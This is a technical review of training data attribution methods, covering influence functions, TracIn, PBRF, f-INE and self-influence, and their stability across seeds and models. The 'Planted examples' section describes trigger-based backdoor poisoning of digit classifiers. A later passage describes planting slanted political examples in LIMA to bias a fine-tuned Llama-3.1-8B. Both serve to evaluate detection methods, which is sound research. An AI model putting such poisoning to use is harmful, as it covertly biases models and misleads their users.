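Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) followed up K and Søgaard's result in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, testing whether leave-one-out effects can be distinguished from noise. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 images of three digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one measured if the true average were zero. With different starting weights, the p-values averaged 0.33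 for digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With the same starting weights and different batches, they averaged 0.025 for digits and 0.49 for CIFAR-10.

Their test probably overstates the problem because it estimates noise from every pairing of a model trained with the image and one trained without it, including pairs with different starting weights. A comparison matched by seed, like the one in *LoRIF*, would cancel some of that noise. But K and Søgaard matched the starting weights within each leave-one-out comparison and still found almost no agreement between runs.

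They conclude that the leave-one-out effect should not be the standard, partly because removing an example changes every later training step, so the final change in loss is not due to that example alone. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit among examples. But someone who deletes an example and retrains gets all of those later changes too, so the leave-one-out effect, averaged over enough runs, is still the right quantity for data cleaning.

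### Near-duplicates hide each other

K and Søgaard also argue that an example's influence depends on the other examples, even for models with a single best solution and no randomness. The leave-one-out effect can therefore miss two neighbouring points that together hold a decision boundary in place, and it could miss copies of a mislabelled email in the same way.

Checkpoint TracIn and the gradient similarities give near-duplicates similar scores. Idealised TracIn may give a higher score to whichever comes first in training, since training on the first leaves less loss for the second to reduce. This may be why its top-10% overlap fell to 19% when the data order changed, while checkpoint TracIn's was 79%. *f-INE* shows the effect of order directly by swapping the first two training images of one digit class. The image that moved from first to second received a much lower score.

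*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in models trained on synthetic tasks to make predictions from tables. Tasks that could stand in for each other sometimes swapped places in the rankings. Influence scores for individual tasks had a stability of 0.85 across seeds and checkpoints. Adding up the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism raised this to 0.91, and raised TracIn's stability from 0.80 to 0.84.

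The same reasoning is grounds to doubt a popular check on attribution methods, in which researchers copy a training example into the test set and expect the method to rank the original first. K and Søgaard point out that a different example near the decision boundary may affect the copy's loss more than the original does. Ko and colleagues used a check of this kind on CIFAR-10, so some of the results they counted as failures may have been correct.

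### Averaging the scores over 20 runs

K and Søgaard's remedy is expected influence, the average of an example's scores over many runs with different starting weights and data orders. To test it, they trained two separate sets of 20 networks, averaged the scores within each set, and compared the averages. As a baseline, they compared pairs of single runs. On MNIST, the top-10% overlaps and rank correlations were:

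| Score | Overlap, single runs | Overlap, averages of 20 | Correlation, single runs | Correlation, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 17.5% | 25.8% | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence functions | 28.9% | 28.9% | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| Idealised TracIn | 21.9% | 18.6% | 0.485 | 0.709 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 62.4% | 81.7% | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Representer points | 67.5% | 93.5% | 0.935 | 0.995 |

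Averaging worked well for checkpoint TracIn, representer points and the two gradient similarities, but did nothing for influence functions. A likely reason is that the inverse Hessian multiplies small differences in nearly flat directions by large factors, so a few extreme values can dominate an average of 20 scores. K and Søgaard observed that small changes to the damping changed the scores a lot, which fits this explanation.

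Idealised TracIn was unusual in that averaging raised its correlation but not its overlap. Its final correlation of 0.709 and overlap of 18.6% are close to the 0.75 and 20% expected from a score that only separates the two classes. Averaging may have removed the noise and left scores that reflect little besides the class labels.

The leave-one-out effect improved on MNIST, but its correlation stayed at about zero on CoMNIST. With 1,000 training images, averaging the effect over 20 runs requires training the network about 20,000 times, compared with 20 times for the gradient-based scores.

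A stable average can still be wrong. Nguyen, Seo and Oh averaged several scores over many models in the same way, and none of the averages correlated with the averaged leave-one-out effects on the three-digit task. Grad-Cos was also much more stable than the leave-one-out effect it was supposed to estimate (average p-value 0.003, compared with 0.33), and they advise distrusting such scores. They also argue that an average should be reported with a measure of its spread. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further and try to predict how the training data changes the whole distribution of results.

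### Planted examples

K and Søgaard had rejected the leave-one-out effect as a standard for judging influence scores, so they used backdoor poisoning instead. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a small visual mark, or trigger, to some training images and gives them the wrong label. The network learns to associate the mark with that label.

K and Søgaard added a trigger to 100 of the MNIST training images of 0s and relabelled them as 1s, then did the same to 100 test images. On CoMNIST, they added a trigger to images of As and relabelled them as Bs. A network that has learned the MNIST trigger classifies a test image containing it as a 1 because of the poisoned training images, so under a good score those images should rate as more helpful to that prediction than the clean ones. They trained 20 networks, averaged the scores, and compared the mean for the poisoned images with the means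 for the two clean classes.

On MNIST, every averaged score that K and Søgaard tested passed. On CoMNIST, only Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did. Representer points and Grad-Dot failed, although their averages were very stable on that data, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 between the two sets of networks. A stable score is therefore not necessarily valid. K and Søgaard's summary, that the most stable scores did worst in this test, doesn't fit their result for Grad-Cos on CoMNIST.

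Influence functions passed the poisoning test on MNIST even though their averages showed no agreement between sets of networks. The test compares the mean scores of groups, and the mean over 100 poisoned images can be informative even when the individual scores are mostly noise. Unstable scores may therefore help to decide whether a suspicious batch of data matters, but not which of its examples to delete.

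The test is also easier than data cleaning because it uses test images that carry the trigger, which a person looking for unknown problems wouldn't have. It doesn't include deleting the flagged images and training another network, so it doesn't show whether those images harm other models.

### Depth, width and weight decay

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which predates K and Søgaard's work, tested whether influence functions predict the leave-one-out effect within a single run. It measured that effect by removing an example and continuing to train the same network, as Koh and Liang had done. This kind of result is compatible with K and Søgaard's, since a formula can accurately predict what happens to one network even if a network trained from another seed behaves differently.

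Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, and fell considerably as they added layers.

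On MNIST, the correlation also fell as networks got larger. With weight decay and the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for LeNet (an early convolutional network), and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on the test image, dropping to 0.29 for LeNet on one with a typical loss. Weight decay didn't always help, and several networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

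On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that the effects they measured meant much at that scale. When they trained the network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68, a change that would obscure the effect of any single training image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, and suggest that the original trend came from too few repetitions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, they found, as Basu and colleagues had, that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks.

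Epifano and colleagues blame much of the poor performance of influence functions on how researchers measure accuracy. In one example, two networks both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, but the values themselves matched in only one of them. When they removed an image and continued training on MNIST, the test loss jumped around, as if the network had left the minimum where the formula applies. Basu and colleagues had found that continued training and training from scratch gave similar results, so the two papers disagree about how far the first can replace the second. Epifano and colleagues claim only that these tests can't show that influence functions are inaccurate, not that the functions are accurate.

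Another reason for the mismatch, according to Bae and colleagues, is that influence functions approximate a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect when a network hasn't fully converged.

In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) studied networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, which behave almost like a simpler model called a kernel predictor. For that model, the effect of removing an example can be calculated with an exact formula that takes little compute. On pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, the formula's predictions for the 40 most influential images had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 with the effects of actual retraining. The predictions generally became more accurate as the networks became wider, the opposite of the trend that Basu and colleagues found with the Hessian formula.

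Their analysis also explains one way the Hessian formula fails. The formula uses the network's error on a training example after it has learned from that example, but the true effect depends on the error of a network that never saw it. A weakly regularised network fits nearly every training example, so the first error is close to zero even when the second is large. This is the gap that Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for by dividing by 1 − h. For very wide networks, Zhang and Zhang show that the formula misses at least roughly this share of the true effect:

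λ_min / (λ_min + λ),

where λ is the strength of the regularisation and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a table of similarities between the training images. If the two are equal, the formula misses about half of the effect, and as λ approaches zero it misses nearly all of it. The error was also larger for unusual training images, which is a drawback when searching for mislabelled ones.

A sufficiently wide network of this kind learns almost the same function from any starting weights, so its leave-one-out effects should barely depend on the seed. This also matters for K and Søgaard's argument, because it means that instability across seeds is not inherent to neural networks. But Zhang and Zhang trained only the first layer, started from very small weights, and used all the data at every step, which removed much of the randomness of ordinary training.

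### How far 0s and 1s can support a general verdict

K and Søgaard describe influence functions as extremely unstable in general, but their evidence comes from tasks where single examples hardly matter. A network that separates 0s from 1s almost perfectly has a loss near zero on most test images. Removing one of about 500 similar 0s changes that loss very little, so any change is mostly noise. One would therefore expect near-zero correlations between runs, even if the few examples with large effects were the same every time.

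Mislabelled examples might be among the few whose effects are consistent across seeds. A 0 labelled as a 1 conflicts with hundreds of correct labels, so its effect could be larger and more consistent than that of an ordinary image. K and Søgaard's stability figures don't show whether this is so, because they cover all the training images together. Testing it would require repeating the experiment with some labels flipped and calculating separate figures for the flipped images. In most of their experiments, Nguyen, Seo and Oh did find some pairs of training and test images with consistent effects, but such pairs were rare.

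K and Søgaard also used only four runs per comparison. The six pairs these runs form are not independent, and K and Søgaard give no margins of error. But the instability isn't limited to their two data sets. Nguyen, Seo and Oh saw it on CIFAR-10, and *f-INE* also reports low agreement between runs for influence functions and TracIn on MNIST.

Other work reports much steadier scores. Influence scores in *From Behavior to Provenance* had a stability of 0.85, and *Make Every Example Count* describes self-influence as considerably more stable than the scores K and Søgaard studied. Vary and colleagues found that retraining noise, relative to the signal, was about 18 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on the question-answering task. A stability figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, so anyone who wants to delete data based on influence scores would have to measure the scores' stability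 on their own model and data.

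## Definitions of influence that allow for random training

If two training runs on the same data give different models, it is unclear what a single score per example should describe. K and Søgaard's expected influence averages the scores over runs, but this only helps if the scores estimate the right quantity. Rege (2026) argues more generally in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that we must decide what an approximation is meant to estimate before we can judge its accuracy.

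Bae and colleagues define influence as the response of one trained model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define it as a change in the distribution of models over many training runs. *f-INE* defines it as how easily someone could tell from the results of training that an example was missing.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence functions and the leave-one-out effect into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because retraining from random weights can reach a different solution than continuing from the trained weights. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their trained values. The non-convergence gap arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training would change their parameters even with no example removed. The last two parts are calculation errors that arise because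 the formula approximates a nonlinear response as linear and a solver only estimates the inverse Hessian.

In most of the neural networks they tested, the two calculation errors were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They wrote that question down as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the set of parameters θ that minimises

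(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x, z is the example to remove, and setting ε = 1/n removes it fully.

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output y, minus the loss at the old output yˢ, minus the change that the slope at yˢ would predict:

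D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

For the squared loss this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which replaces the original labels with the network's own predictions. The first term is therefore smallest at θˢ, even if training stopped early. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which undoes what the network learned from it. The third term, the damping, penalises movement away from θˢ.

The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how far the PBRF can be from retraining. Suppose λ = 1 and training stops early, at θ = 1. Continuing training without the 10 raises θ to 2, because the model had not fully fit the other numbers. Under the PBRF, θ instead falls to −0.29, because the PBRF only reverses the 10's upward pull on θ and does not continue the unfinished training. The influence function gives −0.125, close to the PBRF and far from the retrained model.

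Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, removed 20 random images one at a time, and compared the influence function's predictions of the test loss with three measured values. The table gives linear correlations, except for the last column:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training from the final weights | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
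|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 images, each correlation for retraining is too noisy to interpret alone, but together they show no consistent relation. The retrained networks started from the same weights as the originals, so a new seed would be unlikely to improve the match. The rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet matters for data cleaning, which depends on the order of the scores.

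Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often the more useful quantity, because the effect of training for longer is only a nuisance. This effect arises when someone continues to train the same network. A data cleaner wants to know how two networks differ when both are trained from scratch for the same number of steps, so the effect doesn't arise.

We can't use the PBRF to answer this because θˢ appears in two of its three terms. These terms keep the new parameters close to one run's parameters, and the new outputs close to that run's predictions, including its mistakes. A run from another seed has a different θˢ and so a different PBRF. In the example with four numbers, removing the 10 from the model stopped at θ = 1 raises the PBRF's loss on a test point at 2 from 0.5 to 2.6, so the 10 counts as helpful. If training had reached the minimum at θ = 4, removing the 10 would lower the loss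 from 2 to 0.65, so it would count as harmful.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues reduce this dependence slightly by averaging over a distribution of parameters instead of using a single set of parameter values.

### The distribution of models over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from a distribution of models, because the starting weights and batches are random. Any measurement of the model, such as its loss on a test example, therefore has a distribution too. They define a training example's distributional influence as the difference between that distribution when the example is in the training data and when it is left out.

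Ways to measure the difference include the change in the mean (the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds), the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

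The choice of definition can change which data looks most important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random subsets from a data set and ranked them by the measured effect of their removal. On MNIST, the top 10% by change in mean overlapped by 54% with the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but by only 11% with the top 10% by change in variance, about what chance would give. Each top 10% contains only two subsets, but the figures are averages over many test points.

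### From unrolled differentiation to influence functions

Computing these differences directly would take many training runs. Starting from a slower method called unrolled differentiation, Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions can approximate them. Unrolled differentiation follows a training run step by step and tracks how far the parameters would have moved if example z had been missing. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that this method doesn't require the model to have converged and can reflect the order of the batches. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), influence functions are unsuitable for training in several stages because they can't reflect when the model saw an example.

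Let rₜ be the estimated displacement of the parameters after t steps. Each step updates it by

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) bₜ gₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, Hₜ is the Hessian on the current batch, B is the batch size, gₜ is the gradient on z, and bₜ is 1 if the batch contains z and 0 otherwise. The first part carries the existing displacement forward, and shrinks it in directions where the loss curves upwards. The second part adds a new push whenever z is in the batch.

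Near the end of training, the parameters barely move, so the Hessian and gradient settle to fixed values H and g. Averaged over batches, the update becomes

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − η(H rₜ − g/n).

The displacement r stops changing when H r = g/n, or r = (1/n) H⁻¹g, which is the influence function's estimate of the shift. For the model that predicts a mean of 4, removing the 10 with η = ½ gives successive displacements of −0.75, −1.125 and −1.31, which approach the influence function's estimate of −1.5.

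This argument applies near whichever local minimum the run reaches, so the loss doesn't have to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest region. The full theorem also requires that the loss is smooth, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that training settles at a minimum and not at a saddle point, where the displacement would grow without limit. The gradient on z must have no component in directions where the loss is flat. Even then, the displacement from unrolled differentiation can be partly in flat directions, and influence functions leave out that part. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, that part was negligible, and late in training the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9.

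The result suggests that we can predict the outcome of retraining without z by training many models on all the data and shifting each one by its own influence estimate. The shifted models are then treated as a sample of the models that retraining would produce. The sample as a whole can be about right even if an individual shifted model differs from the one that retraining with the same seed would produce.

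However, each shift moves a model only slightly around its current minimum, so the shifts would miss the change if removing an example made runs more likely to end at one minimum than another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from an idealised distribution concentrated on the parameters with the lowest training loss. That derivation assumes that the removed example has the same loss at all those minima, which rules out a change in their relative probabilities.

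Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor agreement between influence functions and the leave-one-out effect to earlier work using too few runs. On the concrete data, they trained 500 models with all the examples and another 500 without each of four chosen examples. Predictions for individual models had close to zero correlation with the results of retraining, but the correlation between the averages approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. This supports their view that the effects are real but hidden by noise. Four examples are very few for a correlation, though, and the predictions came from exact unrolled differentiation, not influence functions.

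### Deleting the same images for ten seeds

The pruning experiment bears more directly on whether flagged examples harm other models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten SWIN transformers, a type of image network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each with a different seed. They then used EK-FAC to estimate how removing each image would change each model's validation loss, and compared two ways of choosing 5,000 images to delete. In the first, they chose the images that looked most harmful to each model separately, which gave ten different sets. In the second, they chose the images that looked most harmful on average across the ten models and deleted that same set for every model. They retrained every model with its original seed.

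Both approaches gave higher average test accuracy than training on all 50,000 images, and the shared set gave the larger gain. Average validation loss showed the same pattern. If the scores had been accurate for each seed, the separate sets should have done at least as well as the shared one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the average effect over runs better than the effect on a particular run.

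This is evidence of transfer between seeds, since using the scores of nine other models led to better deletions for the tenth. The test is incomplete because the retraining used the same ten seeds as the scores. The deletions changed the batches, but an eleventh seed would have been a cleaner check. The gain could also occur if the theorem were wrong, because averaging ten noisy estimates of the same harm should make the estimate more accurate.

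### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* observes that an average can hide important differences. Suppose that removing training example A always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. Both removals raise average accuracy by 0.1 points.

Someone training only one model may prefer to delete A, because the gain is certain, while deleting B has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Deleting B is better for someone who trains several models and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of k runs gains the full point is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, so the expected gain of the best run is 0.19 points for two runs and 0.65 for ten. Deleting A gains 0.1 points however many runs there are.

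*f-INE* therefore defines influence through a hypothesis test. An observer sees a result of training, such as the loss on a test example, and decides whether a given training example was in the data. The observer may wrongly conclude that the example was removed (a false alarm) or fail to detect that it was (a miss). The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. An example is more influential when its removal is easier to detect.

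With no other randomness, A would be more influential than B by this definition, because every run without A would reveal that A was removed. If accuracy otherwise varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which example is more influential depends on the false-alarm rate. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms would miss the removal of A 74% of the time and that of B 86% of the time, so A is more influential. With 0.1% false alarms, the miss rates are 98% for A and 90% for B, so B is more influential.

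To rank examples anyway, *f-INE* reduces the curve to one number, μ. An example has influence μ if noticing its absence is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where α is the false-alarm rate, β is the miss rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect. The paper justifies the normal form with a result like the central limit theorem: if training consists of many similar steps that each reveal a little, the combined trade-off curve approaches this shape. That result gives only an upper limit on what the final model reveals. It also removes the problem with A and B by assumption, since one number can't distinguish a small reliable effect from a large rare one.

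Estimating μ from its definition would take hundreds of training runs with the example and hundreds without, so *f-INE* uses a shortcut. At regular points in one run, it measures the similarity between the gradient on the test example and the average gradient on each of two batches, one with the training example and one without. It subtracts the signal from a second network to remove shared trends. It then tries every threshold for separating the two resulting sets of values and keeps the μ with the largest absolute value.

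The shortcut measures something narrower than the definition. Its values come from different points in one training run rather than from different seeds, and neither network trains without the example. Keeping the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to make examples with no influence appear influential.

The main experiment tested whether the score could find planted text. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, the researchers added 50 negatively slanted examples to LIMA, a set of instructions with exemplary answers, and fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the combined data. Negative answers to ten test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence on the test questions and compared *f-INE* with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

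The top 20% of the *f-INE* ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. *f-INE* placed one of them, a story about Biden's childhood with only a subtle slant, in the top 10% because its gradient was very similar to the test gradient at a few checkpoints. LESS averaged that similarity away. Over the full data set, the *f-INE* scores also varied 64% less relative to their size across three seeds. The experiment didn't include deleting the flagged examples and fine-tuning again, so it doesn't show how much a new run would improve.

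### What a score implies about a new run

The costs of the three approaches differ mainly in how much training it takes to check a score:

| Definition | Models trained to compute scores | Training needed to check one example directly |
|---|---|---|
| PBRF | One | Half as many epochs as the original run, starting from its final weights |
| Distributional influence | Ten in the pruning experiment | Hundreds of runs with the example and hundreds without |
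| *f-INE* | Two, including the auxiliary network | Hundreds of runs with the example and hundreds without |

The PBRF describes how an existing model would respond to a small correction, which is useful to someone who plans to adjust that model and keep it. Checking the PBRF takes little compute because it doesn't describe the result of a new training run.

Distributional influence can be used to predict the average of new runs with the same training procedure, but the next run may not improve. If the test statistic is the final loss and its distribution is normal, the μ in *f-INE* can be used to quantify this uncertainty. For a harmful example with μ of size 1, a run without the example would have a lower loss than a run with it 76% of the time. With μ of size 0.1, the figure is 53%, so deleting the example would make little visible difference to a single run. The gradient-based shortcut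 doesn't directly estimate these probabilities.

None of the definitions covers a change of architecture. The PBRF penalises the distance from θˢ, which is undefined for a network whose parameters don't correspond to those in θˢ. The other two describe distributions over seeds and batches for one fixed training procedure. Because they compare outputs, one could extend them by also choosing the architecture at random. This would require training models of each architecture, and the resulting average would apply only to the architectures included.

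All three definitions also assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Rege points out that this assumption fails when a model helps to generate its own training data, as in reinforcement learning and some later stages of language-model training. Removing an early example then changes what the model does next, and therefore the data it later learns from. Rege gives a case in which an example's influence changes sign if the learner collects the later data again instead of keeping it fixed.

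## Self-influence on noisy text, across seeds and architectures

K and Søgaard found that influence on test examples changed almost completely from run to run, but people looking for wrong labels usually rank training examples by self-influence. In 2023, Irina Bejan, Artem Sokolov and Katja Filippova tested this ranking on text in *Make Every Example Count*. They compared the rankings from separately trained models, deleted the highest-scored examples and retrained, and checked the scores against expert judgements of the data.

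| Data | Task | Training examples | Model | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | German–English translation, from web pages | 100 million | Transformer-base, trained from scratch | Very high |
| Natural Questions | Answering Google queries from Wikipedia passages | 276,000 | LongT5-base or LongT5-large, pretrained | Low |
| TriviaQA | Answering trivia questions from long documents | 88,000 | LongT5-base, pretrained | Very low |
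| Wikipedia Toxicity | Classifying comments as toxic or not | 144,000 | BERT-base or T5-base, pretrained | High |

"Low" is relative: about a third of the annotations in Natural Questions are debatable, and another 16% are wrong.

Most of the scores came from a version of influence functions that *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) had applied to large models. It finds the few directions in which the training loss curves most and ignores all the others. Self-influence is then approximately

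I(z, z) ≈ Σₖ (∇L(z) · vₖ)² / λₖ,

where vₖ is one of the 30 directions kept and λₖ is the curvature along it. Dropping the nearly flat directions should make the scores steadier, but it also leaves out the directions in which a single example can have the most influence.

### Same model, larger model, different attention

Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned LongT5-base on Natural Questions twice, with different seeds, data orders and batch sizes. They then kept those settings fixed and changed the model, either from LongT5-base (220 million parameters) to LongT5-large (770 million) or from one type of attention to another. Attention is the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another. One type covers only nearby words, and the other adds summaries of more distant passages. The table gives rank correlations, with top-10% overlaps in brackets:

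| Layers used for the scores | New seed, order and batch size | Base and large | Two attention types |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.78 (78%) | 0.63 (68%) | 0.59 (61%) |
| All | 0.80 (78%) | 0.62 (68%) | 0.59 (60%) |
| Last two | 0.93 (88%) | 0.43 (42%) | 0.29 (42%) |

K and Søgaard's correlations for influence functions on test examples were below 0.07, but the studies differed in more than the kind of influence. LongT5 starts from pretrained weights, so two fine-tuning runs begin with nearly the same weights, while K and Søgaard's networks started from random ones. K and Søgaard also used about 1,000 training images rather than 276,000 questions, and inverted the full damped Hessian instead of keeping 30 directions.

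Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the translation model had none and its scores still correlated at 0.73 to 0.77 between runs. The inverse Hessian is a more likely cause. Checkpoint TracIn, which doesn't use it, was already fairly stable in K and Søgaard's experiments on test examples, and its self-influence scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 in Bejan and colleagues' experiments. Separating the causes would require computing both self-influence and influence on test examples for the same models, and Bejan and colleagues computed only self-influence.

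### Why the last layers agree across seeds but not across models

Dividing the correlation between base and large by the correlation between seeds gives a rough estimate of how well the two models would agree without noise. This assumes that the correlation between seeds shows how reliable a ranking is, and that both models' scores are equally noisy. The estimate is 0.81 for the first layers and 0.46 for the last. Noise from single runs therefore accounts for much of the disagreement in the first layers but very little in the last, where the two models differ in which questions score as unusual.

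One explanation is that a layer's gradient depends on both the error at the network's output and the layer's input. For the last layers, that input consists of features computed by the layers before them. Two runs from the same pretrained weights compute similar features and make similar errors, so their scores agree. LongT5-large was pretrained separately, so its features and errors differ. The first layers work close to the words themselves, which are the same for both models, so an odd text can stand out in either. But the error reaches the first layers only after passing back through all the others, which could add noise that differs between runs. Bejan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

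Exactly one model in each pair answered correctly on 8.6% of test questions when the models differed in seed, 12.8% when they differed in size and 13.5% when they differed in attention type. Agreement between the scores mostly fell as this percentage rose, though three pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern.

The choice of layers also affects what the scores detect. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) fine-tuned four language models on standard text tasks with artificial errors, deleted the 30% of examples with the worst influence on validation data, and retrained with ten seeds. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than those from layers at either end of the model. These scores measured influence on validation examples, so the result may not carry over to self-influence.

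### Averages over many models

Bejan and colleagues compared single runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had measured self-influence directly, by training thousands of image networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They defined the memorisation of an example as

P(correct | example included) − P(correct | example left out),

where "correct" means that the network predicts the recorded label. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, they repeated the measurement with four architectures. The sets of memorised images were similar, and they differed more when the architectures differed more in accuracy. This suggests that self-influence is partly a property of the data that single runs obscure, at least for models of similar ability.

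Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, training the whole network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. Full retraining gave 18,099 images a memorisation value above 0.25, but the shortcut gave only 38, because the lower layers had already learned the labels of the images left out.

A later test supports the need for averaging. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores of how difficult each image is. One score was the length of the image's gradient. It gives the same ranking as single-checkpoint TracIn self-influence, because the product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, an image's rank typically differed between two such averages by 3% to 10% of the data set, depending on the score.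 Harder images, which a search for errors would flag, generally varied more. Kwok and colleagues warn that identifying mislabelled examples from a few runs is error-prone.

They also found that about 85% of the variation among the scores followed a single scale of difficulty. But changing the architecture shifted the difficulty of many images by more than chance would explain. For most of the scores, eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two network families apart without error.

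Agreement across models is easier to find for kinds of text than for individual texts. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pretraining runs of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, some differing only in their seeds. They scored each text by how far its training step moved the model towards its final parameters. Literature scored relatively well early in training, and science and technology scored relatively well later. This pattern was broadly the same across the runs. But these are averages over many texts, and they could agree even if no two models flagged the same individual texts.

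### Deleting the highest scores

Bejan and colleagues next removed the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained the same architecture. They tried several cut-offs and reported the best result among the three choices of layers. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The question-answering figures are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, and the toxicity figures are accuracy.

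| Training data | Test data | Share removed | Full data | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | News translation | 90% | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Toxicity | Comments from another site | 10% | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Toxicity | Toxicity | 5% | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | 78.1 | 77.5 |
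| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | 78.1 | 74.6 |

The gain on Paracrawl is large enough to be convincing even without a comparison with random removal. Training lasted 200,000 steps of 128 sentence pairs, or about 26 million pairs, so the model never got through the full 100 million. It would have made fewer than three passes over a random tenth of the data, and that repetition would hardly have added nine points.

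This is also the strongest evidence of transfer in the experiments. The Paracrawl scores came from a model trained on a smaller, cleaner translation data set, and the deletions helped a model trained on Paracrawl. The scoring model had not trained on the Paracrawl pairs, so it could not have memorised their errors, which probably made the errors easier to find. For the same reason, the scores were not strictly self-influence.

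The 0.6-point drop on Natural Questions is weak evidence of harm. When two models disagree on 8.6% of about 7,800 test questions, differences of a third of a point are common by chance. The score on TriviaQA fell 3.4 points when a tenth of its questions were removed, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Bejan and colleagues suggest that filtering helps less on test data from the same source as the training data because both contain the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned the annotators' habits does better on that test data. On TriviaQA, which has few errors, a simpler reason is that the highest-scored questions were mostly good ones.

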